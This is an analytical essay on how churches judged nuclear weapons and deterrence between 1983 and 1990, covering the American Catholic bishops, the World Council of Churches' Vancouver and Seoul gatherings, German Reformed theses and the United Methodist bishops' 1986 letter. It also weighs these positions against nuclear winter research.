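Archbishop Philip Hannan of New Orleans led the opposition in Chicago. He proposed amendments to soften the judgments on first use and deterrence, and the other bishops rejected them almost unanimously. "I didn't expect to be so alone," he told Lackey. He accused his colleagues of "blatantly disregarding" the pope's will by making specific judgments on complex issues.

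The bishops had an answer to this in paragraph 186, where they said they were applying the pope's evaluation through their own prudential judgments, so they did not claim his authority for the details. Bernardin had also discussed the third draft with John Paul II, as he told the bishops in a confidential memo that Time reported. Hannan's complaint does have some merit as advice, because most people heard that the bishops had condemned first use, and few read the notes about how binding the condemnation was.

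A related complaint was that the letter confused religion with party politics. *The Apostolic Mission of Catholic Bishops in the Political Order*, in Crisis Magazine, acknowledged that no other bishops' statement on a political issue had set out Catholic social teaching so carefully, but said that the second draft mixed this teaching with partisan positions. The third draft partly answered this by grading the authority of its statements more clearly, but that could not satisfy someone who believed that bishops should state principles and leave policy to others. The bishops rejected that view, writing that they could not be content with "simply restating general moral principles".

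Other critics thought that the bishops had misjudged what the weapons do. Crisis Magazine's *A Letter from Catholic Clergy and Laity*, a rival statement, distinguished between exploding nuclear weapons and using them to intimidate. A country that has them can coerce a country without them and never fire one, which is also a grave danger to justice, liberty and peace. The signers saw deterrence as a protection against this coercion. The bishops largely agreed about the danger, and it was one of their reasons for not condemning deterrence. The two sides mainly disagreed over how much weaponry the protection required.

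Four days before the Chicago meeting, Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's secretary of defense, said in a speech at Fordham University that American policy agreed with many principles in the third draft. But he argued that giving up first use of nuclear weapons would mean paying for larger conventional forces, and that peace required modern, accurate missiles in the United States. The bishops were prepared to accept the cost of conventional forces. They disagreed with him about the missiles because they feared that such accuracy would lead the other side to expect a first strike.

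Cardinal John Krol had testified for the bishops in 1979 that the church could tolerate deterrence while there was hope of disarmament. If that hope disappeared, he said, the church's attitude "would almost certainly have to shift" to condemning even the possession of nuclear weapons. Crisis Magazine's *The Phenomenon of Rhetoric* pointed out that the letter's second draft had dropped "almost". The critic was right to object, because the omission turned a prediction about church teaching into something like an automatic consequence. The final letter's account of Krol's testimony quotes a different passage, on Catholic dissatisfaction with deterrence.

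### The case for condemning deterrence

Some bishops wanted the conference to go further. The letter acknowledges "many strong voices within our own episcopal ranks" that challenged deterrence. They argued that any use of nuclear weapons, deliberate or accidental, might quickly escalate into something that no moral purpose could justify. They also argued that deterrence had not led to substantial disarmament, though the church was tolerating it on the understanding that it would. Their third argument was that a government could quote a conditional acceptance of deterrence while ignoring the conditions.

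The bishops answered that condemning deterrence on grounds of risk "requires highly technical judgments about hypothetical events" (paragraph 192). This reply is weak by their own standards, because forty paragraphs earlier they had condemned first use on the strength of expert forecasts about equally hypothetical events. They would have done better to argue that a government can replace first use with conventional forces, but may have nothing to replace its whole deterrent with against a nuclear-armed enemy. They had the material for this argument in paragraphs 174 and 175, which discuss the independence of nations.

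The bishops gave no real answer to the historical argument or the warning about misuse. They said they recognized the intellectual ground and the religious sensibility behind these objections, then proposed steps toward disarmament. Their third criterion does make the historical argument relevant, because it ties the acceptance of deterrence to progress on disarmament. But they set no deadline for that progress and did not say who would decide that it had failed.

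### The French bishops

The French bishops, whose country had its own nuclear weapons, were more favourable to deterrence. *Gagner la paix* ("Winning the Peace"), which they adopted in November 1983, argued that threatening to use a weapon is not the same as using it, so the threat need not be as wrong as the act. It held that a nation forced to choose between giving in to blackmail and making a counter-threat may choose the counter-threat as the lesser evil, so long as it does not pretend that the evil is a good.

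The American bishops had taken the opposite view of threats, holding that it was wrong to intend to kill the innocent even to prevent a war. The difference mattered more for France than for the United States because France's arsenal was too small to destroy the Soviet Union's forces. France relied instead on threatening Soviet cities, and under the American bishops' rule it could not rightly have intended to carry out that threat.

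## The World Council of Churches from 1983 to 1990

Less than three months after the American bishops voted in Chicago, the World Council of Churches opened its Sixth Assembly in Vancouver. The delegates went further than the bishops by condemning the production and deployment of nuclear weapons as well as their use, which left no room for a conditional acceptance of deterrence. But their most quoted clause states a judgment without arguing for it, and other Christians supplied most of the theology that might support it.

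### The Vancouver assembly

The assembly ran from 24 July to 10 August 1983. TSF Bulletin (1983), a magazine for theological students, reported nearly 5,000 registered participants, including 835 delegates and more than 800 people with press credentials. The Council then had 301 member churches in over 100 countries. Zvi Werblowsky, an Israeli scholar of religion who attended as an observer, thought the Council's leaders did not want a fight over the Middle East because they had other priorities. According to a report filed with the World Council of Churches' *Statement on the Middle East* (1983), the first priority he listed was the Council's role "as the spearhead of the struggle for nuclear disarmament".

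Spencer (1983), in *Churches protest arms race*, traced much of the controversy over this priority to delegates from poorer countries, who feared that the developed nations' preoccupation with nuclear war would push human rights and social justice aside. The physician Helen Caldicott, who told the assembly that nuclear war was the most urgent problem facing the human family, tried to show that the two causes were the same. She said that the arms race, at 700 billion dollars a year, was already depriving two thirds of the world's children of food, clothing and shelter (Farlinger, 1983).

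The delegates debated a draft Statement on Peace and Justice on 4 August. Some wanted a more balanced text. Others favoured wording that people could at least read as a call for unilateral nuclear disarmament, and several insisted on strong demands for justice. One proposal was to retitle the statement "No peace without justice". Archbishop Kirill of the Russian Orthodox Church, responding for the working group on threats to peace, agreed that churches must proclaim the link between peace and justice.

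The sharpest criticism came from John Habgood, the new Anglican archbishop of York. In November 1981 he had chaired the Council's public hearing on nuclear weapons and disarmament in Amsterdam, whose findings the Council published as *Before it's too late* (1982). The assembly's drafters built on that report, but Habgood thought they had distorted its balance. According to TSF Bulletin, he complained that they exaggerated where the report was carefully worded, and that they confused theological judgments with practical recommendations, which the report had kept apart, much as the American bishops had separated principles from applications.

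Habgood had clashed with the assembly's more radical members at a forum on deterrence a few days earlier. Ron Sider, an American evangelical theologian, hoped for a "peace revival" on both sides of the Iron Curtain and wanted countries to defend themselves with the non-violent methods of Gandhi and Martin Luther King. Habgood answered that Christians had to work in a political world "where dreams are not enough". He also opposed civil disobedience against nuclear programmes, because voters could use the ballot box. A Californian training for the Anglican priesthood, on trial for trespassing at a laser development site, replied that her state had voted for a nuclear freeze and nobody had listened. The assembly sided with her and asked member churches to explore non-violent protest, including civil disobedience.

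Spencer reported that fewer than five of the 835 delegates opposed the final statement. Arnold (1983), in the eyewitness account *Jesus Christ the Life of the World*, adds that several British delegates felt unable to vote for the statement's nuclear proposals, more from political realism than from lack of urgency. Both reports can be true if the British delegates abstained. The near-unanimous vote therefore somewhat overstates the agreement, particularly among churches in Britain, which had its own nuclear weapons.

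### Making the weapons a crime

In the central clause, the delegates called on churches to declare without qualification that producing and deploying nuclear weapons, as well as using them, is "a crime against humanity", and to condemn all three "on ethical and theological grounds". The Council's central committee quoted the sentence in 2009 and attributed it to William Thompson, an American Presbyterian (World Council of Churches, 2009).

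"Crime against humanity" is a legal term that the Allies used at Nuremberg to prosecute Nazi leaders for atrocities against civilians. It fits the nuclear destruction of a city well enough, but it fits production less well because a warhead in a bunker has not yet killed anyone. To condemn the warhead as well, the delegates needed a further premise, for instance that anyone who deploys a weapon intends to use it, or shares the guilt for making its use possible. The clause doesn't include one. A defender of deterrence would reply that governments deploy the weapons so that nobody will use them, and the French bishops made a version of this argument in November.

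The delegates also urged churches to press their governments for "an international legal instrument" that would outlaw possession as well as use. This is hard to reconcile with the moral verdict. If possession is a crime, a government should give up its weapons at once, whatever its enemies do. A treaty takes years to negotiate, and each government normally waits for the others to sign. Including both the verdict and the treaty gave delegates something to vote for whether they wanted unilateral disarmament or negotiations. Habgood's complaint about confusing theological judgments with practical recommendations applies here.

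The clause does not identify its theological grounds. It names humanity as the victim, so it covers the killing of the innocent and the danger to humanity's future, but it does not mention any wrong to the Creator. The assembly came closer in a passage that Spencer quotes: "Our world, God's world, has to choose between life and death". The phrase "God's world" implies that God owns the world, which is a premise of creation theology. The choice comes from Deuteronomy, where Moses puts it to the people of Israel. But the cries that the delegates said they heard were those of millions of people struggling to survive or crushed by military power. A war that destroyed only fish and forests would not be a crime against humanity, so the clause does not depend on a doctrine of creation.

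### The German Reformed declaration

German Protestants had already worked out in more detail what condemning nuclear weapons on theological grounds might involve. In October 1981 the Evangelical Church in Germany, the main Protestant body in West Germany, issued a memorandum on peace that renewed a formula from 1959. Under this formula, the church had to accept renouncing weapons as a Christian way of acting, but also recognize that Christians could "still" take part in the attempt to secure peace in freedom by nuclear weapons.

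The Reformed Alliance, an association of Calvinist congregations, churches and individuals, rejected the second half of that formula. Its governing board published seven theses in June 1982. Reuter's *Konfession und Ethik in der Friedensverantwortung der Kirchen* compares them with the Evangelical Church's memorandum and two Catholic texts.

The board's first thesis was that peace is a question of confession, traditionally called a *status confessionis*, meaning that Christians affirm or deny their faith by how they answer it. Reuter draws three features of a *status confessionis* from the history of the Protestant churches: the issue must touch the substance of the faith, Christians lose their normal freedom to reach different moral conclusions about it, and it raises the question of who still belongs to the church. The term almost inevitably reminded German Protestants of the Barmen Declaration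 of 1934, which opposed the Nazi-inspired heresy inside their own churches. The board therefore stated that it was inviting others to a binding decision and was not threatening to excommunicate anyone.

In the third thesis, the board declared that faith in God as creator and preserver of the world is incompatible with developing, deploying or using weapons of mass destruction. It explained that such weapons can exterminate the human beings whom God loves and has chosen as covenant partners, and can lay waste to creation.

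The argument is that someone who believes God made and sustains the world cannot consistently prepare to destroy it. The German board treated providence, God's care for the world, as a reason to refuse nuclear weapons, whereas the World Council's delegates in 1948 had used it as a reason not to despair. The thesis puts human beings first but names the devastation of creation as a second injury, so part of the objection would stand even if no people died.

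Creation was only one of the board's grounds, and probably not the main one. In Reuter's reading, the declaration centres on the belief that God has already reconciled the world through Christ, an idea that owes much to the Swiss theologian Karl Barth. On this view, people who threaten each other with annihilation are denying that reconciliation. In its last thesis, the board appealed to the hope of a new heaven and a new earth, and condemned as "blasphemous" any speculation that a nuclear catastrophe might fulfil biblical prophecy.

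The board also supplied the premise missing from the Vancouver clause. It called developing, producing and stockpiling nuclear weapons sin because doing so makes their use possible, and argued that a deterrent threat is credible only if the government is ready to carry it out. It concluded that Christians must answer the weapons with a "No without any Yes".

Reuter admired the clarity of the board's position but doubted that it settled as much as the board supposed, since confessing the faith does not by itself get rid of the weapons. On policy, the board recommended gradual disarmament with first steps by the West, much as the Evangelical Church did. Its members also disagreed about whether Christians must always renounce violence. Those who thought they need not were saying that armed defence was still permissible for the time being, which is close to the "still" that the board had attacked.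 Reuter concluded that the quarrel was partly rhetorical, because Christians could join in the same unconditional No and yet remain free to disagree about whether to keep an army.

The idea of a confessional issue applied more clearly to apartheid. According to the Reformierter Weltbund's *Ihr werdet meine Zeugen sein* (1984), the World Alliance of Reformed Churches, meeting in Ottawa in 1982, declared a *status confessionis* over apartheid and called any theological or moral support for it heresy. Defenders of apartheid had justified it from the Bible, so the Alliance had a false teaching to reject. Most defenders of nuclear deterrence instead argued that the weapons prevented war. That is a prediction, and a church cannot easily call a mistaken prediction heresy.

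The board of the Reformed Alliance (Reformierter Bund) returned to its third thesis decades later in *Die Welt, unsere Angst und der Gott des Friedens* (2019), quoting it against the nuclear arsenals that remained. The board also called for an international ban on fully automated weapons, objecting that they make it easier to go to war, dehumanize violence and carry out death sentences without trial, and that using them means accepting civilian deaths. It did not apply the argument from creation to these weapons.

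The Vancouver delegates reached nearly the same verdict on nuclear weapons as the German board. Both condemned the weapons even if they are never used, but the Vancouver clause does not make that position a test of faith.

### From Vancouver to the member churches

A World Council assembly cannot bind its member churches, so the clause gained authority only where a church adopted it. The United Church of Canada did so a year later. In the United Church of Canada's *Confessing Our Faith in a Nuclear Age* (1984), its General Council affirmed the Vancouver declaration, having earlier declared that "the arms race runs counter to the gospel". The title suggests something like the German board's position. The action that followed was modest, since the council resolved to go on pointing congregations to print and audio-visual resources. (The version on the church's website condemns the weapons on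 "ethical and ethological grounds", a misprint that nobody has corrected.)

The Christian Church (Disciples of Christ), an American denomination, used almost identical words in 1985. They appear in a collection of church statements in Sojourners, an American Christian magazine. The collection also includes a more specific charge from 1978, when the Mennonite Central Committee, the relief and peace agency of a pacifist tradition, called nuclear deterrence "a form of idolatry" because it involves trusting in nuclear weapons. Idolatry means giving a created thing the trust or obedience that people owe only to God.

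The charge of idolatry explains why possession is wrong better than the charge of crime does. If the wrong lies in trusting the weapon, people commit it as soon as they rely on the weapon, whether or not anyone ever fires it. A church could adopt the Vancouver formula with this argument in mind, or the German appeal to the Creator, or neither. This latitude probably made the formula easier to adopt, but it also makes the formula's spread poor evidence that churches agreed about creation.

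### Afghanistan and the charge of bias

The assembly's critics objected less to the nuclear clause than to the statements adopted alongside it. The delegates had forcefully condemned American policy in Central America. But in their resolution on Afghanistan, which the Soviet Union had invaded in 1979, they noted the suffering there without blaming anyone and called for a Soviet withdrawal only as part of an overall political settlement.

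A Norwegian delegate proposed an amendment to strengthen the resolution by demanding immediate withdrawal. The amendment would also have deleted a call to stop outside arms supplies to the Afghan opposition, so some delegates had a separate reason to oppose it. It failed by 306 votes to 278, with 35 abstentions.

Danny Collum, an associate editor of Sojourners, thought this vote had seriously damaged the moral authority of the whole assembly. He described the war that the United States was funding in Central America as perhaps the only current crime equal to the Soviet one, and wanted the assembly to condemn both, possibly in one resolution. He also praised the assembly's statement on the arms race.

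The Council officially replied that a strong condemnation might force the Russian Orthodox Church to leave the Council or expose it to reprisals from the Soviet government. Arnold reports that the committee that drafted the resolution also said that its recommendations followed those of the United Nations, which offered the best hope of a settlement, and that it had consulted the churches of the countries involved, as it usually did. Archbishop Kirill warned that the amendment would endanger the fellowship among the churches.

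Collum answered with the example of South Africa. The assembly had called for disinvestment, although it was illegal there to do so. The government had taken away Bishop Desmond Tutu's passport for some months for calling for it, and he still supported the assembly's resolution. But the cases differ, as Collum himself mentions, because most South African churches had decided to accept the risk and the Russian delegates had not. The assembly would have been accepting it on the Russians' behalf. Even so, the Council's policy unfortunately meant that a government could get milder criticism by being more dangerous to its own churches.

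The charge of bias is weaker against the nuclear clause, which applies to Soviet missiles as much as to American ones. Arnold found it remarkable that East European delegates had voted for it, since the Soviet Union was a nuclear power. But it was an easier vote than the one on Afghanistan, because the clause accused no government by name and a Russian bishop could support it without appearing to criticize his own.

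### Justice, peace and the integrity of creation

The delegates settled the argument over priorities by committing the Council to work on both peace and justice until the next assembly, seven years later. The resulting programme added a third subject and became known as "justice, peace and the integrity of creation". The Council used "integrity" to mean the worth and wholeness of the created world. German churches instead used *Bewahrung*, or preservation, which emphasizes people's duty to creation rather than a quality it has.

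East German participants had wanted all the churches, including the Roman Catholic Church, to convene a universal peace council in the near future. Instead, a long process of joint study and commitment followed. Paulos Mar Gregorios, an Indian Orthodox bishop, wrote in *Justice, Peace and the Integrity of Creation* that the process was meant to guide churches toward just, peaceful and environmentally healthy societies, and to bring them into closer unity as they worked. He reported that some people in the Council worried about the second aim and asked whether unity would now rest on a shared social programme instead of a shared belief in the Trinity and the Incarnation.

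The phrase soon affected how the Council discussed nuclear technology. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, the Council's concerns were about people: the safety of nuclear workers, official silence about known risks, and citizens' right to information. Three years later, a Council consultation on nuclear energy stated that people often "violate the integrity of creation" and had now put its survival at risk. According to the Council, the consultation also proposed that energy policy respect future generations, justice and public participation. Here the Council treated damage to creation as a wrong in itself, but it was discussing power stations and energy policy, not nuclear war.

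The programme culminated in a convocation in Seoul from 5 to 12 March 1990. Its final document, *Now is the Time* (World Council of Churches, 1990), contains ten affirmations, which the Council lists in a later text. Several concern human society, including those on God's option for the poor, the equal value of all races and the divine origin of human rights. One affirms the peace of Jesus Christ. Two are directly about creation, affirming "the creation as beloved of God" and that "the earth is the Lord's".

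Either of these two statements would support a charge of offending the Creator that does not depend on human deaths, which the Vancouver clause did not. If God loves creation, destroying a forest injures something God loves, even if nobody lived there, and if the earth belongs to God, whoever ruins it has damaged someone else's property.

The delegates in Seoul disagreed about whether humans have a unique status in creation. Ron Sider, who attended as an observer for the World Evangelical Fellowship but had full voting rights, moved to add a statement that God had created "people alone" in the divine image. Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Welcomed, but Not Their Theology* reports that it passed only after the delegates removed the word "alone". Sider regretted that they had not affirmed humanity's unique status. This matters for judging nuclear war because, if only humans bear God's image,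 killing them is a different kind of offence from killing animals, however many species die. Without "alone", the text does not commit churches to that difference, but it does not deny it.

### What the combined doctrine gained and blurred

Emilio Castro, the Council's general secretary, said participants had agreed that "without justice there is no ecological solution to the world's problems", and that without peace there was little hope for justice or the environment. Joining justice, peace and ecology also answered the complaint from poorer countries in 1983, because nobody had to choose between opposing missiles and opposing hunger. It gave churches one reason to care about all three, which was that the world and everyone in it belong to God. Ten days after Seoul, the central committee placed the programme "at the heart of an ecumenical vision for the next millennium".

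Describing nuclear war and soil erosion in the same terms made the churches less precise about what each danger is and who can stop it. A nuclear war would begin with decisions by a few people, and a handful of governments could prevent it by dismantling their weapons. Soil erosion comes from the ordinary work of millions of farmers, many of whom have no alternative. Churches can sensibly ask for a law against possessing warheads but not for one against farming. The phrase "violating the integrity of creation" describes both harms but doesn't help in deciding whether the remedy is prohibition, regulation or a change in how people live.

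Castro's causal claims are also open to doubt. Governments at peace can cut down forests, and an unjust government can sign a disarmament treaty. The three problems affect one another, but a church that makes each depend on the others may find it hard to say which should come first.

Church discussions of threats to creation could also omit nuclear war. Before the Seoul meeting, about 60 people gathered in Madison, Wisconsin, to discuss justice, peace and the integrity of creation as inseparable concerns, and planned to send their conclusions to the Council. Christianity Today, reporting on the forum, described the coming convocation as one "on ecological issues". The participants wrote that God's earth faced a crisis and that the future of life as we know it was grim. In the passage the magazine quoted, they listed dying oceans, disappearing forests, a deteriorating atmosphere, exhausted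 soil and the extinction of species as dangers, but not nuclear weapons.

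## In Defense of Creation: the United Methodist bishops' letter of 1986

A few years before the Madison forum, the United Methodist bishops had treated nuclear weapons as the main threat to creation. In the spring of 1986 they issued two texts under the title *In Defense of Creation: The Nuclear Crisis and a Just Peace*: a pastoral letter short enough to read aloud at a Sunday service, and a book-length foundation document that set out the reasoning. The Catholic bishops had used the created order to show what was at stake, but based their rulings on other grounds. The Methodist bishops wanted the doctrine of creation to support the verdict itself, and they judged deterrence more harshly.

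### Hearings, drafts and the vote

The Catholic letter inspired the project. In July 1985 the Methodist bishops spent two days hearing from theologians, scientists, military experts, members of Congress and Reagan administration officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bishops Prepare Anti-Nuke Letter*. Bishop C. P. Minnick of North Carolina, who led the work with Bishop C. Dale White of New York, hoped to "mobilize the church against the greatest threat to human survival today". Some bishops were already hinting that they might oppose possessing nuclear weapons as well as using them.

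The Council of Bishops tentatively approved a first draft at Wichita, Kansas, in mid-November 1985. The Los Angeles Times' *Methodist Bishops’ Nuclear Denunciation Goes Beyond Stand of Catholics* gives the fullest account. John Warman, a retired bishop, wanted the draft to say more about Jesus. He told his colleagues that some things in it were debatable, but "No one can imagine Jesus using the nuclear weapon." Warman's argument has the advantage of not depending on any forecast about the effects of a war, but it would also count against conventional weapons such as rifles, which is a problem for a church that is not pacifist.

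Lay members also tried to influence the text. Duane Faw, a retired Marine brigadier general who had taught law, wrote a long letter to his bishop, Jack Tuell of Los Angeles, questioning the draft's credibility. Tuell took him to lunch, got one of Faw's wording changes accepted, and successfully opposed a motion that would in effect have committed the bishops to unilateral disarmament. "So the general got a couple of points in the document," Tuell said in the Los Angeles Times article *Anti-Nuclear Stand Creates Heat for Cleric*.

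About sixty active bishops from the United States and abroad voted on the letter in Morristown, New Jersey, on 29 April 1986. A United Press International report in the University Daily Kansan (1986) states that they overwhelmingly rejected amendments to weaken the text, then adopted it without dissent. Regional conferences endorsed the letter that summer. On 14 September ministers read it in churches, including nearly all of the 400 in Southern California and Hawaii, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Methodist Bishops’ Letter on Peace Will Be Read at Services on Sunday*. Many congregations planned to study the foundation document during Advent or Lent.

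The bishops did not claim to speak for a consensus of the church. Minnick described the documents as "pastoral and prophetic words", and Tuell said the bishops wanted to provoke discussion. The bishops also said their conclusions did not bind Methodists. United Press International nonetheless reported that the vote put the church "on record" against American nuclear policy, though only the General Conference could do that.

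The bishops left every Methodist free to disagree with them, which is hard to reconcile with their calling government policies blasphemous and deterrence idolatrous. Christians do not usually treat idolatry as a matter on which believers may differ. The German Reformed board, which used comparably strong language, faced the same difficulty in 1982 but at least argued that the nuclear question was a test of faith.

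### Creation under attack

The letter's argument begins with the stewardship reading of Genesis, in which the world belongs to God and people are to care for it. *Council of Bishops Adopt God's Renewed Creation*, an article by the church's news service, UM News, about a later letter, summarizes the 1986 letter as a reminder that the world is God's creation, a sacred gift that people should receive and nurture with respect.

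The bishops then claimed that people were already abusing the gift. In the Wichita draft they wrote that conflicts among nations, tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, and injustices that breed terror and repression now threatened the whole earth. "The Creation itself is under attack," they continued. "God's sovereignty is denied." The adopted letter kept the first of these two sentences near its opening and followed it with a list of what is in danger: air and water, then trees, fruits and flowers, then birds, fish and cattle, and finally children, women and men.

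The Methodists' list begins with the rest of creation and places human beings within it, whereas the Catholic bishops had named the created order last, after persons and civilization, as the largest thing at risk. The Methodists' objection would clearly apply even to a war that destroyed only fish and forests, so theirs is the plainest statement by any of the three bodies that nuclear war offends the Creator.

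The present tense is puzzling, however, since it is not obvious how creation could already be under attack in 1986, when nobody was fighting a nuclear war. The bishops were partly counting harm from the arms race itself, which they wrote "destroys millions of lives in conventional wars, repressive violence and massive poverty". But this is harm to people, and it doesn't explain how unused missiles harm the rest of creation, such as forests.

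Bishop William Grove of West Virginia offered a better explanation at Wichita. He praised the draft for its emphasis on stewardship and said, "To hold the creation of God hostage to human systems is blasphemy." A kidnapper wrongs the hostage, and the hostage's family, without firing a shot. In the same way, two governments that keep the peace by threatening to devastate the living world do wrong even if they never carry out the threat, because they are using something that isn't theirs for their own political aims. Grove's argument supplies the reason that the World Council left out when it called deployment a crime in its Vancouver clause.

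Grove's image also helps explain the claim about sovereignty. A government that holds the world hostage claims the right to decide whether the world goes on, a right Christians believe belongs only to God. A trustee who bets the owner's property has broken the trust even if the bet succeeds. On this view, taking the risk is itself wrong, however many years of peace follow.

The argument treats the two superpowers alike, since an American warhead endangers the living world as much as a Soviet one. Christianity Today's *Weaving a Seamless Garment out of Peace, Freedom, and Security* reported that the Methodist letter, like a Presbyterian text, tended to regard the United States and the Soviet Union as comparably evil. The argument may partly explain this tendency, which irritated conservatives, but the bishops could have held that the arsenals were equally dangerous to creation without judging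 the governments comparably evil.

The more serious difficulty is that disarmament also carries risk. If one side's disarmament made war or conquest more likely, a careful trustee would have kept the weapons. Stewardship requires the course that poses the least risk to creation, and identifying it takes strategic as well as theological judgment. The bishops therefore needed a further reason to reject deterrence, and they argued that it was idolatrous.

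### Deterrence as an idol

In 1978 the Mennonites had called deterrence idolatrous because it meant trusting in nuclear weapons. The Methodist bishops developed the charge by describing how people treated the doctrine. They wrote that deterrence had "too long been reverenced as the unquestioned idol of national security". It had become a "dogmatic license for perpetual hostility between the superpowers", an excuse for resisting disarmament, and a way to disparage dissent and dismiss other foreign policies. The quotations come from Sojourners' *'Evangelists Of Shalom'* (1986), which welcomed the letter as a challenge to the Catholic bishops.

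A passage in the Wichita draft fits the traditional idea that idols demand sacrifices, whether or not the bishops meant it to. They put the cost of the American military buildup from 1980 to 1985 at $1.2 trillion, more than $20,000 for an average family of four. They wrote that the country was paying for arms with food stamps, rent subsidies, school lunches and nutrition supplements for poor mothers.

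Calling deterrence idolatrous connects it to creation in a way that the charge of killing the innocent does not, because the idea of an idol depends on the distinction between the Creator and created things.

But deterrence is an idol only to people who revere it, and a planner who thinks it a wretched necessity, supports every serious arms treaty and welcomes criticism does not. The bishops seem to have partly recognized this, since their phrase "in its most idolatrous forms" implies that some forms of deterrence are less idolatrous. The charge is therefore persuasive against a political culture that could not imagine living without the bomb, but weaker as a reason to condemn every government that keeps nuclear weapons for the time being.

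White gave reporters a different argument. He said deterrence was fatally flawed because a nation that relies on it must be prepared to launch a second strike, and such retaliation would immorally lay waste to the enemy and possibly to neutral countries. This is the old problem of intending a wrong in order to prevent one, and it applies equally to reluctant and enthusiastic planners. White's argument also depends on how far the effects of a strike would spread.

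### Nuclear winter in 1983

When the American Catholic bishops voted in May 1983, the public had not yet heard of nuclear winter. The atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks had suggested in 1982 that smoke from the fires of a nuclear war could darken the sky. In December 1983, Turco, Toon and colleagues published the calculation that made the idea famous, "Nuclear Winter", in *Science*. Carl Sagan, the astronomer and broadcaster, was one of the five authors and had announced the results that autumn.

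Dust from the explosions blocks some light, but soot matters more, because it absorbs sunlight high in the air and leaves the ground dark and cold. For a war of several thousand megatons, Turco and colleagues calculated that light at the surface could fall to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures to between minus 15 and minus 25 degrees Celsius. They also found that about 100 megatons exploded over major cities might bring months of freezing weather, even in summer. That was less than one per cent of the arsenals, by the count of the Pontifical Academy's scientists.

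In the same issue, biologists led by Paul Ehrlich wrote that a large fraction of the earth's animal, plant and microbial species might die out, and that nobody could rule out human extinction.

These results gave the Methodists a scientific basis for their title that the Catholics had lacked. Political Theology's *On the 25th Anniversary of the United Methodist Bishops’* quotes the foundation document as placing the living world "under the darkening shadows of a threatening nuclear winter". The bishops could now say that a war between two countries would injure creatures everywhere, including those far from any missile strike. Nuclear winter also strengthened White's point about neutral countries, because a second strike aimed only at Soviet territory could ruin harvests in India or Brazil.

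The science was already changing. Turco and colleagues had used a model of a single column of air, which could not represent winds, seasons or the heat that oceans supply to the land. In the summer of 1986, soon after the vote in Morristown, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported in *Nuclear Winter Reappraised*, an article in Foreign Affairs, that three-dimensional models gave much milder cooling, roughly ten degrees in summer over northern land. They considered the most apocalyptic outcomes, including human extinction, extremely improbable, but still expected serious damage to agriculture.

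### Soot, cooling and famine in later research

The world's nuclear stockpile peaked in the year of the Methodist letter, at roughly 70,000 warheads by later estimates, and has since fallen to about 12,000. The reduction has not removed the danger. In *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model*, Robock, Oman and Stenchikov (2007) simulated a war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, which they thought the arsenals of the time could still produce. In the simulation, the global average surface temperature fell by seven to eight degrees, more than the difference between the last ice age and the present, and was still about four degrees down after a decade. The cold lasted in their model because sunlight heated the soot and the warmed air carried it into the stratosphere, where no rain falls to wash it out.

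Most of the deaths would come from hunger. In *Global food insecurity and famine*, Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) modelled how six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 million tonnes, would affect climate, crops and fisheries. They assumed that international food trade would stop.

- With 5 million tonnes, from a war between India and Pakistan using 100 weapons of about Hiroshima size, the calories available from crops and fish fell by about 7 per cent worldwide over the first five years.
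- With 150 million tonnes, from a war between the United States and Russia, they fell by about 90 per cent within three or four years. The researchers estimated that more than five billion people could starve, against some 360 million killed directly.

Shi and colleagues (2025) modelled maize alone and found a similar range. Production fell by 7 per cent in the mildest case and 80 per cent in the worst, with a further loss if damage to the ozone layer let in more ultraviolet light.

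The amount of soot is the least certain number. It depends on how much fuel a modern city contains, whether the fires merge into firestorms, and how high the smoke rises. Reisner and colleagues (2018), at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, simulated fires from the same 100-weapon war and found that little soot would reach the stratosphere, so the effect on climate would be small. Robock and others replied that the simulation modeled a thinly built suburb, which holds far less fuel than a dense Asian city. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2025 that large uncertainties remain at each step from explosion to famine. A United Nations panel of 21 scientists is due to report in 2027.

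Even the worst of these results does not amount to the end of creation. An asteroid impact 66 million years ago wiped out roughly three quarters of all species. In their study of the climate after that impact, Bardeen and colleagues (2017) used estimates of up to 15 billion tonnes of soot, a hundred times the amount in the largest nuclear scenario. Life survived, and mammals prospered. Some people would probably survive a war between the United States and Russia too. In Xia and colleagues' simulations, Australia and New Zealand could still feed themselves.

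The evidence therefore supports the claim that a large nuclear war could kill most human beings, destroy civilization as it now exists and drive many species to extinction, but not the claim that it would end life on earth. The bishops' successors made that stronger claim on their behalf in a 2009 letter, which the United Methodist Church's *Book of Resolutions* quotes. In it, they described the 1986 text as a warning of "the extinction of life on the planet" through nuclear winter.

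The 1986 wording is easier to defend, because a person can attack something without destroying all of it. Someone who slashes a painting has attacked it and wronged its owner, even if most of the canvas survives. If the offence against God lies in ruining what God made and values, five billion deaths and the loss of many species are more than enough to commit it. The bishops' argument did not require the planet to end, and they would have been wiser to say so.

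### The rulings on use and deterrence

The Methodist bishops said "a clear and unconditioned No" to nuclear war and ruled out any use of nuclear weapons, however limited. The Catholic bishops, by contrast, had left open a small possibility that some limited reply to a nuclear attack might be justified.

The Methodist bishops also concluded that deterrence could not receive the church's blessing. Sojourners quotes another version of the sentence, in which deterrence "must no longer receive the churches' blessing" and cannot justify keeping the weapons even for a time. "No longer" implies that churches had blessed it before. The Catholic bishops had done so three years earlier, when they accepted deterrence, in Pfeil's (2014) words, "only as an interim step toward progressive nuclear disarmament".

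The Methodists rejected deterrence partly because, they wrote, "unrelenting arms escalation" had undermined the moral case for it even as an interim ethic, and it no longer helped to bring about disarmament, if it ever had. They were in effect applying the Catholic bishops' condition that deterrence be a step toward disarmament, and finding that the superpowers had not met it. But that finding could change if the superpowers began to disarm. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap all their land-based intermediate-range missiles, and deep cuts in long-range weapons followed, so a defender of deterrence could say that the condition was now being met. The arguments from idolatry and from the willingness to launch a second strike do not depend on the pace of disarmament, so they are better grounds for permanently rejecting deterrence.

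According to the bishops' foundation document, rejecting deterrence "does not necessarily mean immediate, unilateral disarmament". Governments could keep their weapons for a strictly limited time under "an ethic of reciprocity" while they reduced them together in agreed stages.

The Methodist ethicist J. Philip Wogaman, in *On War and Peace*, saw a contradiction here. He argued that the only reason to keep the weapons in the meantime is to deter an adversary who might take advantage if the country gave them up, and that deterrence requires the country to at least seem prepared to use them. He thought the inconsistency forgivable because it reflected real differences among Methodists and the bishops had at least been clear about how terrible any use would be.

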